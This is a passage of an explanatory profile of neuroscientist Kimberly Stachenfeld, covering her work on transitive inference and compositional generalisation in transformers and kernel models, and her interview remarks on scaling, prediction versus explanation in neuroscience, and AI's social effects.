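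The recordings alone could not show that dopamine causes the learning. *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* (Qi, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025), published in the same issue of Nature, found that young birds need dopamine signalling to learn their song and that dopamine tracks the song's quality. Xiao and Roberts suppressed dopamine signalling in adult birds as each song sequence began, and the song gradually deteriorated (*Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, 2026). These results make a causal role much more likely. To test whether the signal after each syllable steers the learning, Kasdin and colleagues proposed raising or suppressing dopamine for particular syllables while a bird is still learning.

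### When networks generalise

If Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, Anna must be taller than Carla. Psychologists call this transitive inference, and many animals can do it. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu et al., 2025) examines whether transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, do it too. Stachenfeld worked on the paper with Jesse Geerts and Claudia Clopath of Imperial College London and her DeepMind colleagues Andrew Liu and Stephanie Chan.

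They gave small transformers seven images with a hidden order, from A at the top to G at the bottom, and trained them to say which of two neighbouring images ranked higher. Then they tested pairs the networks had not compared in training, such as B and D. The training examples don't settle whether B ranks above D, just as rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock does not beat paper. The test therefore showed which of several possible assumptions the networks made.

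In one version the order never changed, so the network could store it in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This network made the transitive inference and did better on images further apart in the order, as people and monkeys do. In the other version the order changed with every example, and the network had to work it out from neighbouring pairs in the prompt. It learned to answer questions about those pairs by finding the matching pair in the prompt and copying its answer, but it failed on new pairs unless they included A or G. Those were easy because the top image always wins and the bottom one always loses.

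However, a transformer can learn to make the inference from a prompt. It did so when its training also included images that were not neighbours, and after training on a different task, working out a linear formula from examples in the prompt. Geerts and colleagues think this second kind of training encourages the network to give each item a single number. If A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's.

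They found a related effect in seven language models. All but the smallest made more correct inferences when told to imagine the items on a number line than when told to imagine them on a circle. The difference was greater when the order contradicted general knowledge, such as a goldfish being larger than a whale, so that the model had to rely on the prompt. The models had to answer yes or no at once, so the experiment did not measure how well they do when they can reason step by step.

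Stachenfeld had worked on a more general version of this problem with Samuel Lippl of Columbia. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024), they studied kernel models, which approximate some neural networks and make predictions based on how similar a new input is to the training examples. They proved that when similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share, the model handles a new combination by adding up values for the parts and smaller combinations it has seen. For a new pair, the model can only add one value for the first item and one for the second.

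This lets the model put things in order, because it can subtract the second item's rank from the first's, but it isn't enough to learn which things belong together. Suppose A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and the model should give a positive answer for a matching pair and a negative one for a mismatch. If the pairs A–B, D–E, A–E and D–B are all new, the model's answers for the first two must add up to the same total as its answers for the last two, because both totals contain the same four values. The first total should be positive and the second negative, so the model cannot get all four right.

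Even when adding is the right method, a model can get new cases wrong because of its training examples. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, a model was trained to add hidden numbers between −4 and 4, but only on pairs that included a 0. It got all of those right, partly by memorising them, but gave only two-thirds of the correct answer for new pairs, such as 4 for 3 + 3. In another task, a cue indicated which of two features to use, but the cue alone also predicted the right answer in two-thirds of the training examples. Some models relied on the cue alone and got every new case wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld also found both problems in larger image-recognition networks, including transformers, but did not test language models.

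## What has she said about neuroscience, language models and the effects of AI?

Stachenfeld used to assume that an intelligent system would need a lot of built-in structure, but she said in a 2024 interview that large language models had made her doubt this. Most of her public opinions concern how much structure such a system needs and a related question in neuroscience, whether a model that predicts what a brain does also helps to explain it. She has said much less about how AI will affect society.

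### The turn to scale

In 2024 she joined a panel on what neuroscience and AI have to offer each other, held in Lisbon at COSYNE, an annual conference on computational neuroscience. In Brain Inspired's *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel* (2024), Tony Zador, a co-founder of the conference, credited neuroscience with every significant advance in neural networks except the transformer. Alex Pouget, another co-founder, replied that Zador's examples were 40 or 50 years old. He also said he had heard that DeepMind was "basically shutting down the neuroscience section".

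Stachenfeld described the mood at DeepMind as "let's scale it up". The company had some good methods, so for now it would do less science and make its models bigger until they stopped improving. She had long felt strongly about brain-inspired AI but didn't claim to know whether it would matter in the long run. At the time, she was more excited about using AI to study the brain. She said that understanding the brain is "its own imperative", and she disliked hearing neuroscientists justify a project by saying that AI can't yet do what the brain does.

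Middlebrooks, who had moderated the panel, interviewed her a month or two later and published the conversation that September. He asked whether DeepMind had failed in its mission to use knowledge of the brain to make better AI. She laughed and said "I guess", then disagreed. As she remembered it, the mission was to solve intelligence, and neuroscience was only one route the company thought might work. Its neuroscientists had chosen questions about the brain that were also open problems in machine learning, such as how to keep learning new things. They had also done work with little connection to the brain, including the learned simulators.

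But she agreed that much of this was in the past, and said that DeepMind's neuroscientists had "largely been pivoting". The main reason she gave was the success of scaling. One paper, from OpenAI, had shown that language models improve predictably with more data, more computing power and a larger network. Another had shown that large models can suddenly acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. She said scale was "a really reliable knob to turn" for anyone who wanted to turn money into better models. She had called the change a swing of the pendulum, and admitted that she liked the metaphor because it made neuroscience sound as if it was coming back.

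Pouget's rumour was at least exaggerated. In the same interview, Stachenfeld described recent work at DeepMind's "NeuroLab", and she and her colleagues there published their AI-written models of learning in 2025 and 2026. But those projects fit the change she described, because they use AI to study people and animals rather than the reverse.

In October 2023 she told the Super Data Science Podcast what AI might still learn from the brain. When a neural network learns something new, it tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Someone adding the latest news to a language model doesn't want to retrain the part that produces language. Brains handle this much better, and the hippocampus seems to help by organising new experiences. She compared the problem to buying clothes. More clothes might make her better dressed up to a point, but eventually she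 would barely be able to get through the sweaters to reach the dresses.

She also thought that brain data could add something that text leaves out. Language models learn from what people say and write, but not from what they considered and decided not to say. Recording and modelling brain activity, though, is much harder than collecting text.

Stachenfeld doesn't worry that companies will leave academics with nothing to do. If industry takes up a scientific problem, she told Middlebrooks in 2024, "we should be delighted", because plenty of others remain. But she saw Bell Labs, which did basic research until a reorganisation, as a precedent for DeepMind's change of direction.

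She was more critical of how machine-learning researchers write. In her view, they have an incentive to present every method as completely new, so their papers rarely explain what it shares with other methods. She thought neuroscientists overclaim too, but about how many results their models can explain. She joked that she would rather have a beer with a machine-learning researcher, because that was the only way to find out how one model related to another.

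### Prediction and explanation

Neuroscientists increasingly train large networks to predict brain activity or behaviour. Stachenfeld thinks such a network can be useful because it shows how much of the data is predictable, even if it replaces one black box with another, an objection she raised herself in the 2024 interview. If a network predicts an animal's choices much better than the leading theory does, the theory is missing a pattern. The network can also show which new observations are surprising given the old ones.

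Researchers can learn something about how a network's goal affects its representations by changing only the goal and training the same network again, even if they can't follow all the calculations inside it. Stachenfeld and Fang used this method in their paper when they added a prediction task to a reinforcement-learning system.

She would also like to combine large networks with parts that researchers already understand, as her colleagues Eckstein and Miller had been doing. She thinks neuroscientists shouldn't fight over whether models should be predictive or interpretable, because "we all want both" and the trade-off between them is less rigid than it looks. Researchers might also be able to test a combined model more strictly. If it could generate an animal's detailed movements, they could compare those movements with a video of the animal and not just with an average effect.

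A graph neural network can learn how fluid behaves in a small region and then simulate a much larger one, because it applies the same rule everywhere. A related question had been "gnawing" at Stachenfeld: could a network learn a general rule for how connected parts of the brain affect each other, and learn from data where the parts differ? The main risk is that the brain may not follow the same rule everywhere.

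Success is also hard to define, because insight, unlike prediction, has no score that a computer can improve. This became a practical problem once AI could write scientific models. The Transmitter's *How neuroscientists are using AI*, from November 2025, includes an answer, apparently Stachenfeld's, about using AlphaEvolve to model animal learning. According to the answer, building a model used to be the hard part, and the work encouraged theorists to keep their models interpretable and connected to earlier research. With AI, "creation is easy, but quality is not guaranteed", so researchers must now specify the properties they want.

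Her own team got readable programs only after it made simplicity a goal alongside accuracy. In the 2025 answer, she also said that AI-written code was still not as good as code by skilled programmers, an assessment that quickly became outdated. According to The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought*, AI agents can now produce a working neuroscience model in hours or days instead of months.

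Stachenfeld is also concerned that AI methods may lead neuroscientists to ignore biological details that matter. She raised this on the COSYNE panel after Middlebrooks asked whether AI had hurt neuroscience, and later told him that she worried about it in her own research. A modeller might use a learning method that no brain could use, assuming that the result depends only on the statistics of the data. If the method does affect the result, the conclusion about the brain will be wrong.

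She did not know of a case where this had seriously misled the field, and she thought critics sometimes defined realism too narrowly. A network with unrealistic neurons may still be realistic in that it can do something animals do. Models with more realistic neurons often can't, and she said no model yet achieves both. One detail that may matter comes from her doctoral theory, which produced uneven grids. Her team suspected that ruling out negative firing rates from the start would correct them.

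### How far prediction goes

Dennett's robot firefighter had encouraged Stachenfeld to divide behaviour into high-level goals and low-level actions. She told Middlebrooks in 2024 that she had started many projects thinking, "This obviously will need hierarchy," only to find that an ordinary neural network, trained in a simple way, was "a pretty tough baseline to beat". She still thinks explicit hierarchy can help a network generalise in some settings, but she no longer assumes it is needed. When a network behaves as if it has a hierarchy, she wants to know how that arose.

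Language models had the same effect on her idea of intelligence, which she said she understood less well than five or six years earlier. She had expected that researchers would have to specify some of the categories a system used and how it could combine them. In principle, a large enough neural network can approximate any function, so perhaps the success of language models should not have surprised her, but she had intuitively expected that learning language this way would take too much data or too large a network.

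Looking back, Stachenfeld thought H.M., a patient who could not form new memories of events, might have prepared her for it. He supposedly seemed fairly normal in conversation about something like the weather. This puzzled her, because talking feels like repeatedly "scooping up memories" to find the next thing to say. His impairment became obvious only when a task specifically required the hippocampus. Language models seemed similar to her. They could get a long way by predicting the next word, and went wrong mainly on specific questions about facts or reasoning, or when the answer went against the usual pattern.

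The comparison is a useful warning that fluent conversation can hide a serious deficit. It is weaker evidence for the power of prediction, since H.M. still had most of his brain and his memories from before the operation. Stachenfeld claimed only that prediction "can get you really far", not that intelligence is all prediction.

She also suspects that the design of transformers has helped. Earlier language models were often recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a summary of it after each word, so information about the first word goes through many more updates than information about the last. A transformer keeps the recent words available, labels each with its position, and uses the same operation to relate any word to any other. She said that if someone scrambled the words but each kept its label, the model would do exactly the same thing.

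This makes transformers closely related to the graph neural networks she used for physics, with words in place of particles. As she noted in 2023, the items can also be pixels or physical objects, so the design is useful for much more than language. She hypothesized that a transformer can build many kinds of reasoning from this one way of relating things, but she wasn't sure how to test that. Her later work with Geerts suggests that the design alone is not enough. Some of their transformers could not work out a simple ranking from a prompt until the researchers trained them differently.

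Stachenfeld sees a possible parallel in the brain, where place cells, and similar cells that respond to particular times, might label an experience with where and when it happened. A transformer also learns which parts of the past to attend to, and she finds this a more flexible picture of memory than earlier models in which the influence of the past fades. The biggest biological problem is how a brain could keep so many separate items available.

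### Ten dominoes and a hundred

In the 2023 interview, Stachenfeld called a language model "a calculator for words", though a really good one. She said it could generate ideas for combining neuroscience with materials science, for example, but some would be nonsense and a person would have to decide which were worth pursuing. She did not see it "totally supplanting human cognition".

She also doubted that language models would start from simple rules and construct something more complex than the examples they had seen. They could combine familiar patterns in new ways, which she considered creative in some respects. But she thought a model that had seen a row of 10 dominoes fall would not infer that a row of 100 would do effectively the same.

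Progress in AI has since made that view out of date. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the model had no finished proof to copy.

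Part of the explanation is that developers changed how they train and use language models. In 2023 Stachenfeld observed that a model went through its answer only once, whereas people often think before they speak and imagine how others will react. She joked that she might be proposing "some really anxious machines". In the 2024 interview she said that self-supervised learning, which includes next-step prediction, had "sidelined reinforcement learning to a large degree". On 12 September 2024, the day after Middlebrooks published that remark, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Other leading laboratories soon adopted the approach.

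That year she also described starting with a predictive model and then coaxing it to do what you want. The return of reinforcement learning still fits that description, because reasoning models are trained first to predict and then with reinforcement learning. She had put learning about the world before learning from reward in her dissertation, too.

### Ethics and the effects of AI

Stachenfeld spoke most clearly about the social effects of AI in 2023, when she recommended philosophy to future researchers. Neuroscience affects people directly, she said, because "people are the havers of brains", and AI is already "out in the world doing stuff". She said people have thought about some of the ethical questions for a long time, but in other ways they feel they are "laying down the tracks as the train is going". She thought knowing some ethics and humanities would help researchers consider the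 implications of their work.

In the same interview, Stachenfeld explained the theory that dopamine neurons respond when a reward is better than expected. The host brought up TikTok's algorithm, which he thought kept people watching with a stream of surprises. Stachenfeld said she was "terrified of TikTok" and of it hacking her rewards.

She does not appear to have taken a public position on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), catastrophic risk, regulation, or whether an AI system could be conscious. When the podcast host brought up research on machines that model other minds, she linked the idea to consciousness, but she was talking about how people understand themselves and each other.
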